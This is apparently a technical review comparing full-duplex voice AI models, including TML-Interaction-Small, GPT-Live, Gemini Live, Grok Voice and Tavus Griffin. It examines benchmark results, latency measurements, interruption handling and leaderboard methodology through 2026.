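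To test whether the models detected problems but didn't interrupt, Peng and colleagues had the speaker ask the model at the start to interrupt straight away if anything was wrong or unsafe. Moshi and PersonaPlex still hardly reacted. The researchers also gave both models ten seconds of silence in which to reply. PersonaPlex nearly always spoke, but only 15% of its replies to false claims questioned the claim, and only 7% of its replies to dangerous plans contained a warning. Moshi's figures were 14% and 4%. The models may still have detected the problems without saying so.

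Larger commercial models also rarely interrupt. In *Instruct-FD*, the six systems followed an instruction to interrupt in 1.7–11.7% of cases. Gemini Live had the best overall score, 64.4%, but never interrupted to correct a factual error or a dangerous belief, despite instructions to do so. People chose the expected action in 89.6% of all cases. Tang and colleagues found that systems often said the right thing after the user had finished, which was too late to count.

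The commercial models that Dong and colleagues tested interrupted in 0–9% of the cases where they should have. Moshi interrupted in 67.5%, the highest rate in the test, but none of its interruptions gave the user what the situation called for.

None of this research on timing and interruption tested TML-Interaction-Small. Its CueSpeak score suggests that it follows instructions to interrupt much better than these models do, and one of the lab's examples of such an instruction is "interrupt when I say something wrong". But the lab wrote and ran CueSpeak itself, and the test didn't cover whether the model would warn a user who had never asked for warnings. The demonstration videos "Slouching" and "Danger" are too few to show whether it would.

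AURA 2.0 suggests that developers can train a model to start a conversation unasked. Its training data include remarks that a language model wrote for moments in videos when a comment might be welcome. Its developers tested the model on 25 videos without making any requests, and it made 173 remarks. GPT-4o judged 93 good, 65 neutral and 15 bad because of problems such as factual errors or needless repetition. The remarks were better when the model knew something about the user's concerns from an earlier conversation.

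The developers acknowledge that people differ in how often they want to hear from an assistant. AURA 2.0 typically spoke 3.5 times a minute in that test. At that rate, a user would hear about 210 remarks an hour, and roughly 18 of them would be bad.

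## Benchmark results against GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini Live

Thinking Machines wrote or adapted its own tests of reminders and interjections, but its main results table uses benchmarks that other researchers published. Thinking Machines concludes from those results that its model "dominates interaction quality" and has "state-of-the-art combined performance in intelligence and responsiveness". The first claim is too broad, but the second is better supported, at least against the products in the table.

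### Two projects with almost the same name

The lab calls three of its tests "FD-bench", which could mean either of two unrelated projects. Full-Duplex-Bench is a series of tests by Guan-Ting Lin of National Taiwan University and co-authors. FD-Bench is a set of programs for generating test conversations. In *FD-Bench* (2025), Peng, Chao and colleagues used it to create 293 conversations with about 1,200 interruptions, and tested three open models, including Moshi. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes the two projects as "not interchangeable" and their scores as not directly comparable.

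The lab used Full-Duplex-Bench. The lab's table refers to versions 1, 1.5 and 3, which only Full-Duplex-Bench has. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) also introduced the same four situations that the lab lists for version 1.5.

FD-Bench would have tested repeated interruptions, whereas each trial in version 1.5 contains a single overlap. FD-Bench's simulated user interrupts up to four times in one conversation, and the gaps get shorter as the levels get harder. Moshi successfully answered 62% of ordinary requests at the easiest level and 34% at the hardest.

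### The main results

Full-Duplex-Bench version 1 measures how soon a model replies, version 1.5 measures how it reacts when someone talks over it, and version 3 measures how well it completes tasks with tools. Audio MultiChallenge tests memory and instruction-following over several spoken turns. The Qualcomm Interactive Video Dataset (QIVD) contains spoken questions about what a camera shows, and BigBench Audio contains spoken reasoning questions.

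| Test | Score | TML-Interaction-Small | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Duplex-Bench v1 | Turn-taking latency in seconds (lower is better) | 0.40 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live 0.57, GPT-Realtime-2 1.18, both at minimal reasoning |
| Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 | Average across four kinds of overlap, 0–100 | 77.8 | Best rival 54.3 |
| Full-Duplex-Bench v3 | % of tasks completed exactly (pass@1) | 68.0 with the background model | GPT-Realtime-1.5 55.0 |
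| Audio MultiChallenge | % of conversations passed | 43.4 | GPT-Realtime-2 48.5 at its highest reasoning setting |
| QIVD | % of answers correct | 54.0 | Four of six entries higher, including GPT-Realtime-2 at 57.5 with minimal reasoning |
| BigBench Audio | % of answers correct | 75.7 alone, 96.5 with the background model | 71.3–81.4 for the other instant models |

The lab ran its own model on every test but took some of the rivals' scores from Scale AI, a data company that keeps a public ranking for Audio MultiChallenge, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models.

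The lab also used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. A model can score well on it even if it speaks at the wrong times, so the scores provide little evidence for the claim about interaction.

### Response time

In version 1, a program plays 119 recorded speech clips to the model and times each reply, according to *An LLM Is All You Need*.

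The lead over GPT-Realtime-2 is expected from the two designs. With OpenAI's example settings, a model waits for 500 ms of silence, so it cannot reply within 0.40 seconds.

The lead over Gemini is only 0.17 seconds, and a different test could reverse it. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) reports a median delay of 0.31 seconds for Gemini at minimal reasoning, though on different recordings.

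A low average latency can also hide bad timing. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) points out that version 1 records a latency of zero when a model starts speaking before the user has finished. A model that spoke too early in half the clips and took 0.8 seconds in the rest would also average 0.40 seconds.

Version 1 separately tests how often a model starts talking during a user's pause, but the lab's table gives only the latency. A model can reply quickly and still do badly on the pause test. In *D2* (2026), a full-duplex model based on Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni replied in 0.52 seconds on average and took 99% of the turns it should have, but it started talking in 79% of artificial pauses. The lab's model might do much better, since the lab presents it as tracking whether a speaker is still thinking, but the 0.40 latency figure is not evidence of that.

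Where a tester measures the delay also affects the results. He, Xu and colleagues (2026) timed hosted voice services from the user's end in *InteractionBench*, so their results included network delay. They estimated that delay at about 1.5 seconds for OpenAI's later model GPT-Live. Removing it lowered the model's timing score from 86% to 56%, presumably because many replies that had seemed well timed had started too early.

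GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini also run on their owners' servers. Network delay could have made them look slower in the lab's test, or hidden some of the times they started speaking early. If the lab ran its test program close to its own servers, its model had an advantage that ordinary users would not get.

### Reactions to overlapping speech

Version 1.5 tests how the model handles overlapping speech. While the model is answering a question, a program plays one of four kinds of recording: the user interrupting with a new request, the user saying something like "uh-huh", the user speaking to another person in the room, or a different person talking in the background. The model should answer the interruption and keep speaking in the other three cases.

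The benchmark contains 200 interruptions and about 100 recordings of each of the other kinds, all with synthetic speech. For background speech, the researchers lowered the volume by 15 decibels, removed the high frequencies and added an echo to make it sound distant. GPT-4o uses a transcript to classify what the model said next as a response to the new speech, a continuation of the earlier answer, an expression of confusion, or something irrelevant.

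Lin and colleagues published separate results for the four situations and no overall average. The lab's 77.8 is an average, but the lab did not explain how it was calculated. The simplest method would be to average the percentages of correct reactions in the four situations. The table below shows this average for three commercial systems that Lin and colleagues tested in 2025, and for an imaginary model that ignores everything said while it is talking.

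| System | Answers interruptions | Continues after "uh-huh" | Continues when the user talks to others | Continues over background speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78% | 70% | 2% | 4% | 38.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Live | 33% | 93% | 99% | 30% | 63.8 |
| Amazon Nova Sonic | 24% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 77.5 |
| Imaginary model that ignores all overlap | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75.0 |

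By this method, Nova Sonic in 2025 would have scored almost as high as the lab's model, although it answered fewer than a quarter of interruptions and took more than two seconds to stop talking. A hypothetical model that could not hear while speaking would also have come close. If every clip counted equally, Nova Sonic would drop to 66.7 and the hypothetical model to 59.9, because interruptions make up 40% of the clips.

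The lab's model probably does not get its score by ignoring people, since the demonstrations show it responding while others speak. But the average does not show whether it answered 90% of interruptions or 30%. That number matters much more than the other three to a user who shouts "stop".

The table also suggests why the rivals scored badly in May. GPT-4o Realtime, an older OpenAI model, stopped talking within about a fifth of a second of almost any speech, and then answered remarks meant for someone else. A silence detector cannot detect whom a person is talking to. If GPT-Realtime-2 still reacted in much the same way, it would lose most of the points in two of the four situations. A model that processes the words while it speaks would have an advantage in those two.

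Dong and colleagues object that the test checks whether a model performs an action, not whether the action succeeds. A model passes if it responds to an interruption, even if it later drifts back to the old topic. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* raises a different doubt, that models which alternate between short pieces of input and output, as the lab's does, could stop quickly without making real use of what they hear. The survey calls for tests that change the user's speech and check whether the model's behaviour changes with it. Version 1.5 already does some of this, because a model that reacted the same way to every sound could not do well in all four situations. Publishing the four scores would therefore answer much of this objection.

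### Tasks with tools

In 21 of the 100 scenarios in version 3, the user changes a detail mid-sentence, for example from New York to Boston. Lin and colleagues found these especially hard for the systems they tested. The best system in their study, GPT-Realtime-1.5, completed 59% of the tasks in that category exactly, and the others completed between 18% and 47%.

Results for the same model can vary between testers. In the study by Lin and colleagues, GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 60% of all the tasks, while the lab's table gives it 55%. With only 100 recordings, the margin of error on the 68% scored by the lab's system is about nine points. That system was probably better than GPT-Realtime-1.5 at these tasks, but the 8-point lead based on the study's figure is much less convincing than the 13-point lead in the lab's table.

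The simulated tools also return their results immediately, whereas a real flight search might take several seconds. Version 3 therefore doesn't test the main purpose of the lab's two-model design, which is to keep up a conversation during that time.

### Memory, video and reasoning

The lab's model does less well on tests of knowledge and understanding. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) contains 452 conversations of three to eight turns, recorded by people speaking without a script. It tests whether a model remembers what the user said earlier, keeps following an instruction, avoids contradicting itself, and handles users correcting themselves aloud. The last skill is particular to speech, because people who type can delete a mistake before sending it.

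Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, explains that a conversation counts as a pass only if the model meets every criterion for it. This makes scores look low. If every conversation had four criteria and a model met each one independently 80% of the time, it would pass only 41% of conversations. Scale Labs reports that the highest score in the original study was 54.65%, achieved by a version of Gemini 3 Pro that reasons before it answers.

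The lab's model scored 43.4%, about five points behind GPT-Realtime-2 at its highest reasoning setting, a difference of 23 conversations. The Decoder reports that it scored higher than the rivals' fast settings. Neither comparison is very precise, because each score has a margin of error of four or five points. The result is still good for a model that replies in 0.40 seconds, since GPT-Realtime-2 takes longer to answer at higher settings.

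Scale Labs uses a language model, o4-mini, as the judge. For most models that answer aloud, it gives the judge the text that the model produces alongside its speech. The score therefore doesn't account for mispronounced words or text that the listener never hears. BigBench Audio has a similar limit. *MiMo-Audio* (2025), which follows OpenAI's method, describes transcribing the spoken answers with a speech recogniser and having a small language model grade the transcripts, so a correct answer gets full marks even if the voice is flat or impatient.

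The lab's weakest result is on QIVD, a benchmark introduced in *Can Vision-Language Models Answer Face to Face Questions in the Real-World?* (2025). People point a camera at something and ask about it aloud, and the system has to answer in real time from the picture and the sound. The task is close to how the lab wants people to use its model, but four of the six rival entries scored higher.

The QIVD result fits the concern that a model without a large pretrained image encoder might perform worse on visual tasks. The result isn't strong evidence, because GPT-Realtime-2 leads by only 3.5 points and the rival models may be larger or trained on more video.

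### Settings and borrowed scores

The lab compared its model mainly with rivals at minimal reasoning. According to OpenAI, GPT-Realtime-2's default is "low", one step above minimal. Minimal is a reasonable setting for a speed test because it lets GPT-Realtime-2 respond as fast as it can, but on intelligence tests it makes GPT-Realtime-2 look weaker than it would at its default. OpenAI's announcement instead used higher settings, reporting gains on BigBench Audio at "high" and on Audio MultiChallenge at "xhigh". Neither company reports speed and scores together for the default setting.

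To its credit, the lab included the higher reasoning settings in its table, which shows that GPT-Realtime-2 wins on Audio MultiChallenge with more reasoning time.

Using another tester's scores also keeps the lab from lowering a rival's score through careless testing. The 48.5% for GPT-Realtime-2 matches the 48.45% on Scale AI's own ranking, where it came first among models that answer aloud, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. But different testers may use different judges or instructions, which could explain a gap of a few points.

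GPT-Realtime-2 also did not lead every voice benchmark. The same article reports Artificial Analysis's results on τ-Voice, a test of customer-service tasks, where Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 scored 52.1%, GPT-Realtime-2 39.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at high reasoning 37.7%. Beating GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini on one benchmark is therefore only limited support for the claim of "state-of-the-art".

All the timing tests are limited by their use of recorded audio. A recording carries on regardless of what the model says, while a person who gets an odd reply will laugh, repeat the question or give up. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu et al., 2026) describes an alternative that Scale AI launched in March, which gives users answers from two unidentified models during their own conversations and asks which they prefer. It covers 11 models and more than 60 languages. Real use exposed faults that clean recordings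 might miss, such as GPT-Realtime-1.5 often replying in the wrong language after short, noisy requests. Thinking Machines' model could not have been included in May because only the lab had access to it.

### Which claims hold up

On version 1.5 of the benchmark, the lab's model reacted to overlapping speech better than GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini Live. With 499 clips, the margin of error on each score is about four points, so chance can't explain a gap of 23.5 points. An unusual way of averaging might explain some of the gap, but it would have to favour the lab's model very heavily to explain all of it.

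"Dominates interaction quality" is a broader claim than that. Version 1.5 tests only what a model does when someone talks over it, not whether it waits through a pause, says "mhm" at a good moment or answers in a suitable tone. The comparison is also with turn-based products, which are worst at this kind of task. Those products were the obvious rivals for a company hoping to sell a voice model in May 2026, but beating them doesn't show that the lab's model handled conversation better than PersonaPlex or Seeduplex.

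The claim to the best combination of intelligence and speed is more defensible. The lab's model had the lowest latency of the three and beat the rivals' fast settings on Audio MultiChallenge. The rival that scored higher on that benchmark was slower. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* describes the results similarly, as a lead on interactivity and a deficit to GPT-Realtime-2's strongest setting on intelligence. Smaller full-duplex models reply even faster. NVIDIA measured 0.17 seconds for PersonaPlex, which is far less capable.

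The claim also depends on a trade-off between speed and intelligence, which He et al. did not find among six full-duplex systems. Those with better timing also tended to do better on spoken tasks. A turn-based pipeline with an ordinary text model scored highest on the tasks but second worst on timing. Six systems are too few to settle the question, but high scores on both may be less unusual than the lab suggests.

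### When a quick reply is wrong

Full-Duplex-Bench version 1 rewards a fast reply after every finished turn, but people don't always want one. Someone who says "What was I thinking?" may not expect an answer, and someone who asks a hard question may find an instant reply glib.

Shamsaie and Modarressi built a benchmark, TACT, that takes this into account. It contains 9,728 moments from recorded conversations, a small share of them synthetic. Annotators labelled what the speaker seemed to want at each one, choosing from six options such as an immediate answer, time for reflection, or no answer because the speaker meant to go on. For each option, the researchers worked out when people tend to start speaking, if they speak at all. If H(t) is the probability that a person would have started by time t, and the model starts at time y, the timing penalty is

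∫ w(t) × (H(t) − S(t))² dt,

where S(t) is 0 before y and 1 afterwards, and w(t) gives more weight to the times when people usually speak. Dividing the penalty by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1.

When a speaker pauses but means to go on, people stay silent about 90% of the time, so H never rises above 0.1. A model that starts talking after 0.3 seconds differs from H by at least 0.9 from then on and scores below about 0.2. A model that stays silent differs from H by at most 0.1 and scores at least 0.99. Silence scores very low after a request for an immediate answer, because people nearly always reply.

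GPT-Realtime-2 had the highest overall score of the 11 systems, at 0.47, while people scored 0.86. Moshi's speed put it second under rules like those of version 1, but it came tenth on TACT. Gemini at high reasoning, which waits longer, rose from seventh to second, overtaking its faster setting.

People replied within a second in 78% of cases where the speaker wanted an immediate answer, but in only 12% of cases that called for reflection. Moshi replied that quickly almost every time. The systems were also too slow when an early response was welcome. When the speaker invited a backchannel, people began it before the speaker had finished in 63% of cases, compared with 14% for PersonaPlex and under 6% for the other systems.

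TACT's results had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of the systems, compared with 0.46 for the older rules. The researchers designed the scoring themselves, and annotators disagreed fairly often about what a speaker wanted, so the exact numbers warrant some caution. Shamsaie and Modarressi did not test TML-Interaction-Small, whose 0.40-second average could be excellent or poor by this standard, depending on how much the model varies its timing. If GPT-Realtime-2 was the best system available and scored little more than half as much as people, a model could beat it comfortably and still be far from natural conversation.

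### How real people score

Soltani and Boulianne (2026), in *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue*, checked the same kind of rules by applying them to people. They built French versions of the version 1 tests from recordings of telephone calls between Canadian friends and relatives, and of hotel bookings in which a person secretly played the part of a machine. They scored the human replies alongside those of several voice systems.

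People did not score best on every measure. In the telephone calls, they took an average of 1.6 seconds to reply after an interruption, compared with 0.35 seconds for PersonaPlex. PersonaPlex did better than people only on speed. It responded to 73% of the interruptions, compared with 86% for people, and it could not answer sensibly in French because it is an English model. In the hotel recordings, a simple French chain of speech recogniser, text model and synthesiser scored 3.5 out of 5 for the content of its replies to interruptions, compared with 2.8 for people. That difference could be due to chance, since the comparison rests on only 38 clips, but the difference in reply time is much clearer.

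Friends talking on the phone also started speaking during 19% of the pauses in which version 1 counts speaking as a mistake, and they gave no proper reply to 23% of finished turns. Training a model to maximise these scores would therefore teach it to behave differently from those friends.

The language of the test made little difference to most of the timing scores but a large difference to the content scores. PersonaPlex's replies to interruptions scored 4.7 out of 5 on the English recordings and about 0.15 on both French sets. Public recordings for testing full-duplex models are mostly in English, so the lab's timing results are a poor guide to how well its model would answer in other languages, even though the lab demonstrates the model doing live translation.

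## Rival systems from July to November 2026

OpenAI brought full-duplex voice to ChatGPT with GPT-Live, which it began rolling out to users worldwide on 8 July 2026, while TML-Interaction-Small was not publicly available. OpenAI said more than 150 million people a week were then using ChatGPT's voice and dictation features. By late November, xAI, Google and the video company Tavus had also introduced new live models.

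### GPT-Live in ChatGPT

Paying subscribers got GPT-Live-1, and free users got a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini. Both can say "mhmm" while the user is talking, wait through a pause, and keep quiet if the user asks them just to listen. The user can choose how long GPT-5.5, the background model at launch, spends on harder questions.

OpenAI compared GPT-Live-1 and its mini version with Advanced Voice Mode, the turn-based version they replaced, in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. People preferred GPT-Live-1 in 75.7% of comparisons and the mini version in 69.2%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*. A long conversation is a better test than a recorded clip because the person can react to what the model does. But the overall preference reflects both better timing and better answers, so it doesn't show how much people valued being able to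 talk over the model.

GPT-Live-1 answered questions more accurately than Advanced Voice Mode. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, it scored 84.2% at its high reasoning setting, compared with 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode. On BrowseComp, which asks for information that is hard to find on the web, it scored 75.2%, compared with 0.7%. These gains come mainly from access to GPT-5.5, and a turn-based voice model could also delegate questions to it.

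OpenAI's simulated telecom helpdesk shows the trade-off with speed more clearly. Advanced Voice Mode solved about 30% of the problems and took roughly 385 seconds. The new voice mode, GPT-Live-1, solved about 37% in 225 seconds at its fastest setting. At its highest setting it solved about 65%, but took about as long as Advanced Voice Mode.

GPT-Live launched without video or screen sharing. Users who wanted to show ChatGPT something live had to go back to an older voice mode. OpenAI said it was working on both features.

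### How OpenAI keeps the audio moving

Uberti and Malkani wrote in August that the team had built the system around GPT-Live over the previous six months. OpenAI had therefore started this work well before Thinking Machines announced its model in May.

The design's main rule is to keep audio away from anything that might be slow. Audio travels between the user's device and the voice model on its own path, while searches, tool calls and record-keeping happen elsewhere. A slow search delays its own result but can't make the model's speech stutter. OpenAI also rewrote the program that handles the audio, and about 95% of audio frames now arrive within a delay that only half met before. If audio still arrives late, the connection software stretches it slightly to cover the gap, then plays it a little faster to catch up.

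Long calls were a harder problem, because a model has to run prefill again whenever someone shortens the conversation. OpenAI hides this delay by using two copies of the model:

1. The first copy keeps talking to the user while the system prepares a shorter version of the conversation.
2. The system starts a second copy and prefills it with the shorter version.
3. Both copies run on the live conversation until the second one is ready.
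4. The system switches to the second copy, and the user hears no break.

This is one way around a limitation of the lab's streaming sessions, which can grow only at the end. It requires extra computing power during the switch, and the second copy has only what the shorter version preserves. Uberti and Malkani give no figures for how well GPT-Live recalls details afterwards. Its recall would be worth measuring, because compression made MiniCPM-o lose much of its memory in the tests by Kim and colleagues.

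When a call begins, OpenAI's system also opens a session for the background text model and has it process the initial context before the user asks anything difficult. The first delegated question then takes less time. The session stays open for the rest of the call.

The voice model doesn't divide the conversation into turns, but ChatGPT still needs turns to display a transcript. A server uses timing and partial transcripts to estimate whose turn it is, and treats the newest message as provisional until one speaker has held the turn long enough. If the assistant says "mm hmm" while the user is talking, this usually doesn't become a separate message, but a real interjection often does. OpenAI has kept a form of turn detection but moved it to the transcript display, where a wrong guess makes the transcript untidy instead of cutting the user off.

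OpenAI reduced the number of network round trips from six to one before a call can carry sound. On a connection where each round trip takes 80 ms, that would save 400 ms.

Before launching GPT-Live, OpenAI sent a small but growing share of real voice sessions to both it and Advanced Voice Mode. Users heard only Advanced Voice Mode, while GPT-Live processed the same audio silently. One supporting component became overloaded sooner than OpenAI had predicted from laboratory tests, and a backlog of requests formed. The team began asking how many conversations the whole system could sustain with every frame on time, rather than how many requests each graphics processor could handle.

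The silent test also exposed memory problems in long calls and faults when users hung up. It tested the underlying system well but GPT-Live's conversation less well, because users were reacting to Advanced Voice Mode, not GPT-Live.

### Outside measurements of its timing

OpenAI did not publish a response time for GPT-Live, so Agora, which sells network services for live audio and video, measured it the day after the launch. Agora's *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026) describes playing recorded English speech to an iPhone through an artificial mouth and measuring the delays from recordings of both sides. Agora ran 30 trials in each condition.

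| Measurement | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to first sound | About 1.1 s | About 1.3 s |
| Time within which 90% of replies began | About 1.2 s | 2.3 s |
| Added delay when the network lost 10% of outgoing data | 0.3 s | 2.4 s |
| Time to stop when the user interrupted | About 1.4 s | About 0.9 s |
| Stopped because of background speech | 0 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Stopped because of a cough | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
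| Answered background voices while idle | 4 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

GPT-Live was only slightly faster than its predecessor on a typical reply, but its reply times were much more consistent. When a user interrupted, it took 1.4 seconds to stop talking, half a second longer than its predecessor. Agora attributes the slower stop to GPT-Live waiting for enough evidence that the speech is an interruption, which would also explain its success in ignoring background speech. Network and playback delays also contribute to the 1.4 seconds.

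In a noisy room where nobody was addressing ChatGPT, GPT-Live replied to background voices in four of 30 ten-second periods, which is a new kind of mistake. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 5% to 30%.

Agora's figure of 1.1 seconds for GPT-Live isn't comparable with the lab's 0.40 seconds for TML-Interaction-Small. Agora's includes a phone, a mobile app and the public internet, while the lab's comes from a benchmark it ran on its own model. Outside testers of GPT-Live also get very different results. He et al. estimated the network delay alone at about 1.5 seconds, longer than the whole delay Agora measured. The first sound after the delay may also be only "let me check that" rather than the answer.

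Agora's engineers also noticed, without formally measuring it, that GPT-Live could usually give a reminder after 40 seconds when asked, while the older modes failed completely. Thinking Machines' TimeSpeak test measures much the same ability.

Agora acknowledges that it has a commercial reason to emphasise network problems. It also used only one phone in one place. The large differences in consistency and background speech are unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller ones could be.

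### The developer version and GPT-Live-1.1

OpenAI made GPT-Live-1 available to developers on 10 September for $0.05 a minute. Developers pay separately for the background model, which can be one of OpenAI's or another company's. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) suggests a small model for tasks such as scheduling and GPT-6 Astra for complicated customer problems. The voice model accepts sound and text but not images or video, according to OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-Live 1*.

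One early customer, the language-learning company Speak, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than its previous turn-based systems. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, but the result makes sense because people speaking a new language often pause mid-sentence, and a silence detector can mistake those pauses for the end of a turn.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than GPT-Realtime-2.1, its turn-based model. Artificial Analysis, which runs part of the same benchmark, found hardly any difference. Its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gives GPT-Live-1 94.9% or 97.3%, depending on the background model, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 95.7% at high reasoning.

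The choice of tests probably explains most of this. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* covers pauses, ends of turns, interruptions and backchannels. It leaves out two situations that OpenAI included and that are the hardest for a silence detector: the user talking to someone else, and another person talking in the background.

This also helps explain the lab's results from May. GPT-Realtime-2 at minimal reasoning scores 96.1% on Artificial Analysis' subset, yet in the lab's test of version 1.5, no rival averaged more than 54.3 out of 100 across the four kinds of overlap. If Artificial Analysis weights its four parts equally, GPT-Realtime-2 lost at most about 16 points on interruptions and backchannels combined. It would then have to react correctly in at most about 16% of cases in the other two situations to average 54.3 or less in the lab's test.

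This calculation is rough because different testers may run or score the clips differently. But it suggests that the lab's large lead came mostly from its model ignoring speech that wasn't meant for it, rather than from handling interruptions better.

OpenAI kept adding to the developer version during the autumn. From 15 October, an application could send the growing transcript of a user's speech to a small, fast text model and act on it before the user had finished speaking. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) also records that from 2 November all customers could use GPT-Live to make outgoing phone calls.

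OpenAI released GPT-Live-1.1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 15 October and to developers on 19 November, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI. OpenAI says the new version keeps a more consistent accent when a conversation changes language, and recognises letters and numbers more reliably. Developers can also tell it in ordinary language when to hand a task to the background model. Some had complained that GPT-Live-1 would confirm a request aloud without passing it on. OpenAI published no test results for version 1.1, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

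The accompanying standby mode reduces a cost particular to full-duplex models, which keep running while nobody speaks. After 5 to 60 seconds of inactivity, the model stops and the price falls to $0.02 a minute until someone talks again. For a reception desk with ten visitors and 12 minutes of conversation in an hour, a ten-second limit would cut the price from $3.00 to about $1.61. But a stopped model presumably can't give a timed reminder or notice a sound in the room, so it loses some of the continuous attention that distinguishes full-duplex models.

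OpenAI planned to remove ChatGPT's older voice modes on 11 December.

### Grok Voice 3.0, Gemini 3.8 Live and the November ranking

xAI and Google also had new voice models by mid-November. As of 26 November 2026, Grok Voice 3.0 was third on Artificial Analysis' speech-to-speech index, and Gemini 3.8 Live with extended thinking was fifth. TML-Interaction-Small was not on the list. The table shows the top five entries and four others that are useful for comparison.

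| Model and setting | Index | Spoken reasoning | Full-Duplex-Bench subset | Customer-service tasks | Preference in live calls | Seconds to first sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1, high | 89.1 | 99.5% | Not listed | 82.8% | 1053 | 0.80 |
| Phonic 1, high | 87.1 | 98.9% | Not listed | 79.9% | 1010 | 0.61 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 86.9 | 98.5% | 97.0% | 71.6% | 1053 | 0.81 |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra, medium | 83.2 | 90.1% | 94.9% | 74.5% | 1013 | 1.34 |
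| Gemini 3.8 Live with extended thinking, high | 82.6 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 68.6% | 960 | 1.35 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol, low | 80.1 | 89.0% | 97.3% | 59.3% | 1022 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 74.5 | 91.7% | 96.1% | 30.1% | 1083 | 1.18 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 73.6 | 96.6% | 95.3% | 39.8% | 908 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 64.2 | 71.3% | 72.3% | 26.2% | 1092 | 0.96 |

The index gives equal weight to spoken reasoning, customer-service tasks, people's preferences, and the share of live calls in which the model completed the caller's task. Artificial Analysis dropped the Full-Duplex-Bench score from the calculation in August. The two Phonic models that lead the index have no Full-Duplex-Bench score.

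That score is a poor guide to live conversation. StepAudio 3 Realtime scores highest, at 98.9%, but takes 8.8 seconds to produce its first sound on the reasoning questions. GPT-Realtime-2 scores as well as GPT-Live-1 without being full-duplex, so Grok Voice 3.0's 97.0% doesn't show that Grok can listen while it speaks.

To measure preference, Artificial Analysis has people carry out the same task with two unidentified models, such as booking a dental check-up, and then choose one. It converts the choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time. The index then uses

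score = 100 / (1 + 10^((800 − Elo) / 400)).

A model rated 1000 scores 76 for preference and one rated 1100 scores 85. Because preference makes up a quarter of the index, this clear advantage adds only about two points to the overall score. Extended thinking raises Gemini 3.8 Live's score by nearly ten points on customer-service tasks alone, but callers would be expected to prefer the version without it about two-thirds of the time.

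Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at minimal reasoning, one of the March models that Thinking Machines had treated as turn-based, has the highest preference rating. Its 70-point lead over GPT-Live-1 may be due to chance, because Artificial Analysis's ratings have margins of error of up to 75 points. Still, if callers cared a great deal about full-duplex conversation, one would expect GPT-Live-1 to lead. Short service calls may offer few occasions for the caller and the model to talk over each other. GPT-Live-1 did rate about 70 to 90 points higher than OpenAI's own turn-based GPT-Realtime-2.1.

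### Scores from different versions

The index has changed several times, so scores from different versions can't be compared directly. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-Realtime-2 first with 77.2, an average across reasoning, conversational timing and customer-service tasks. The same model's score of 73.6 in November doesn't mean it got worse. Similarly, xAI advertised 82.9 for Grok Voice 2.0 in July, while Artificial Analysis gave that model 81.3 on 16 November.

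In December the index also switched to version 2.0 of τ-Voice, the customer-service test, which uses different tasks and a different simulated caller, according to Artificial Analysis' *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, the Japanese edition of the methodology. The November page already had charts for version 2.0, but the customer-service scores in its table were the same as on 16 November, so they evidently came from the old version.

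Version 2.0 also gives GPT-Live-1, but no other model, a more responsive simulated caller and extra instructions to hand reasoning and tool calls to its background model. This may be a fair way to test a two-model system, but it makes small differences between GPT-Live-1 and its rivals hard to interpret.

The same caution applies to response times. Artificial Analysis reported 2.33 seconds for GPT-Realtime-2 at high reasoning in June and 1.14 seconds in November. The June figure is nearly six times the lab's 0.40 seconds, while the November figure is nearly three times.

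Scores on BigBench Audio, a spoken reasoning test, are the easiest to compare with the lab's results because the test stayed the same. By late November, 12 entries on Artificial Analysis' list had beaten the 96.5% that the lab's two models scored together in May. GPT-Live-1 scored 90.1%, even though it was backed by GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that a voice model can lose points even when it has a very capable model to reason for it, perhaps by answering some questions itself or by passing them on badly.

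### Griffin and its video face

On 1 October, Tavus introduced Griffin, a model that sees, hears and speaks at the same time and generates video of the on-screen speaker from a single photograph. The newsletter AI Central reports that it produces 25 frames a second in 320 ms chunks of eight frames, with an average delay of 0.43 seconds between sound and video. This is a different measure from the lab's turn-taking latency of 0.40 seconds.

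Tavus had 54 people hold one-minute video calls without knowing what they were talking to. Afterwards, 26 of them (48%) believed they had spoken to a real person, compared with 2.4% of 41 participants for Phoenix-4.5, the company's previous system. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be between about 35% and 61%, but the improvement is much too large to be chance.

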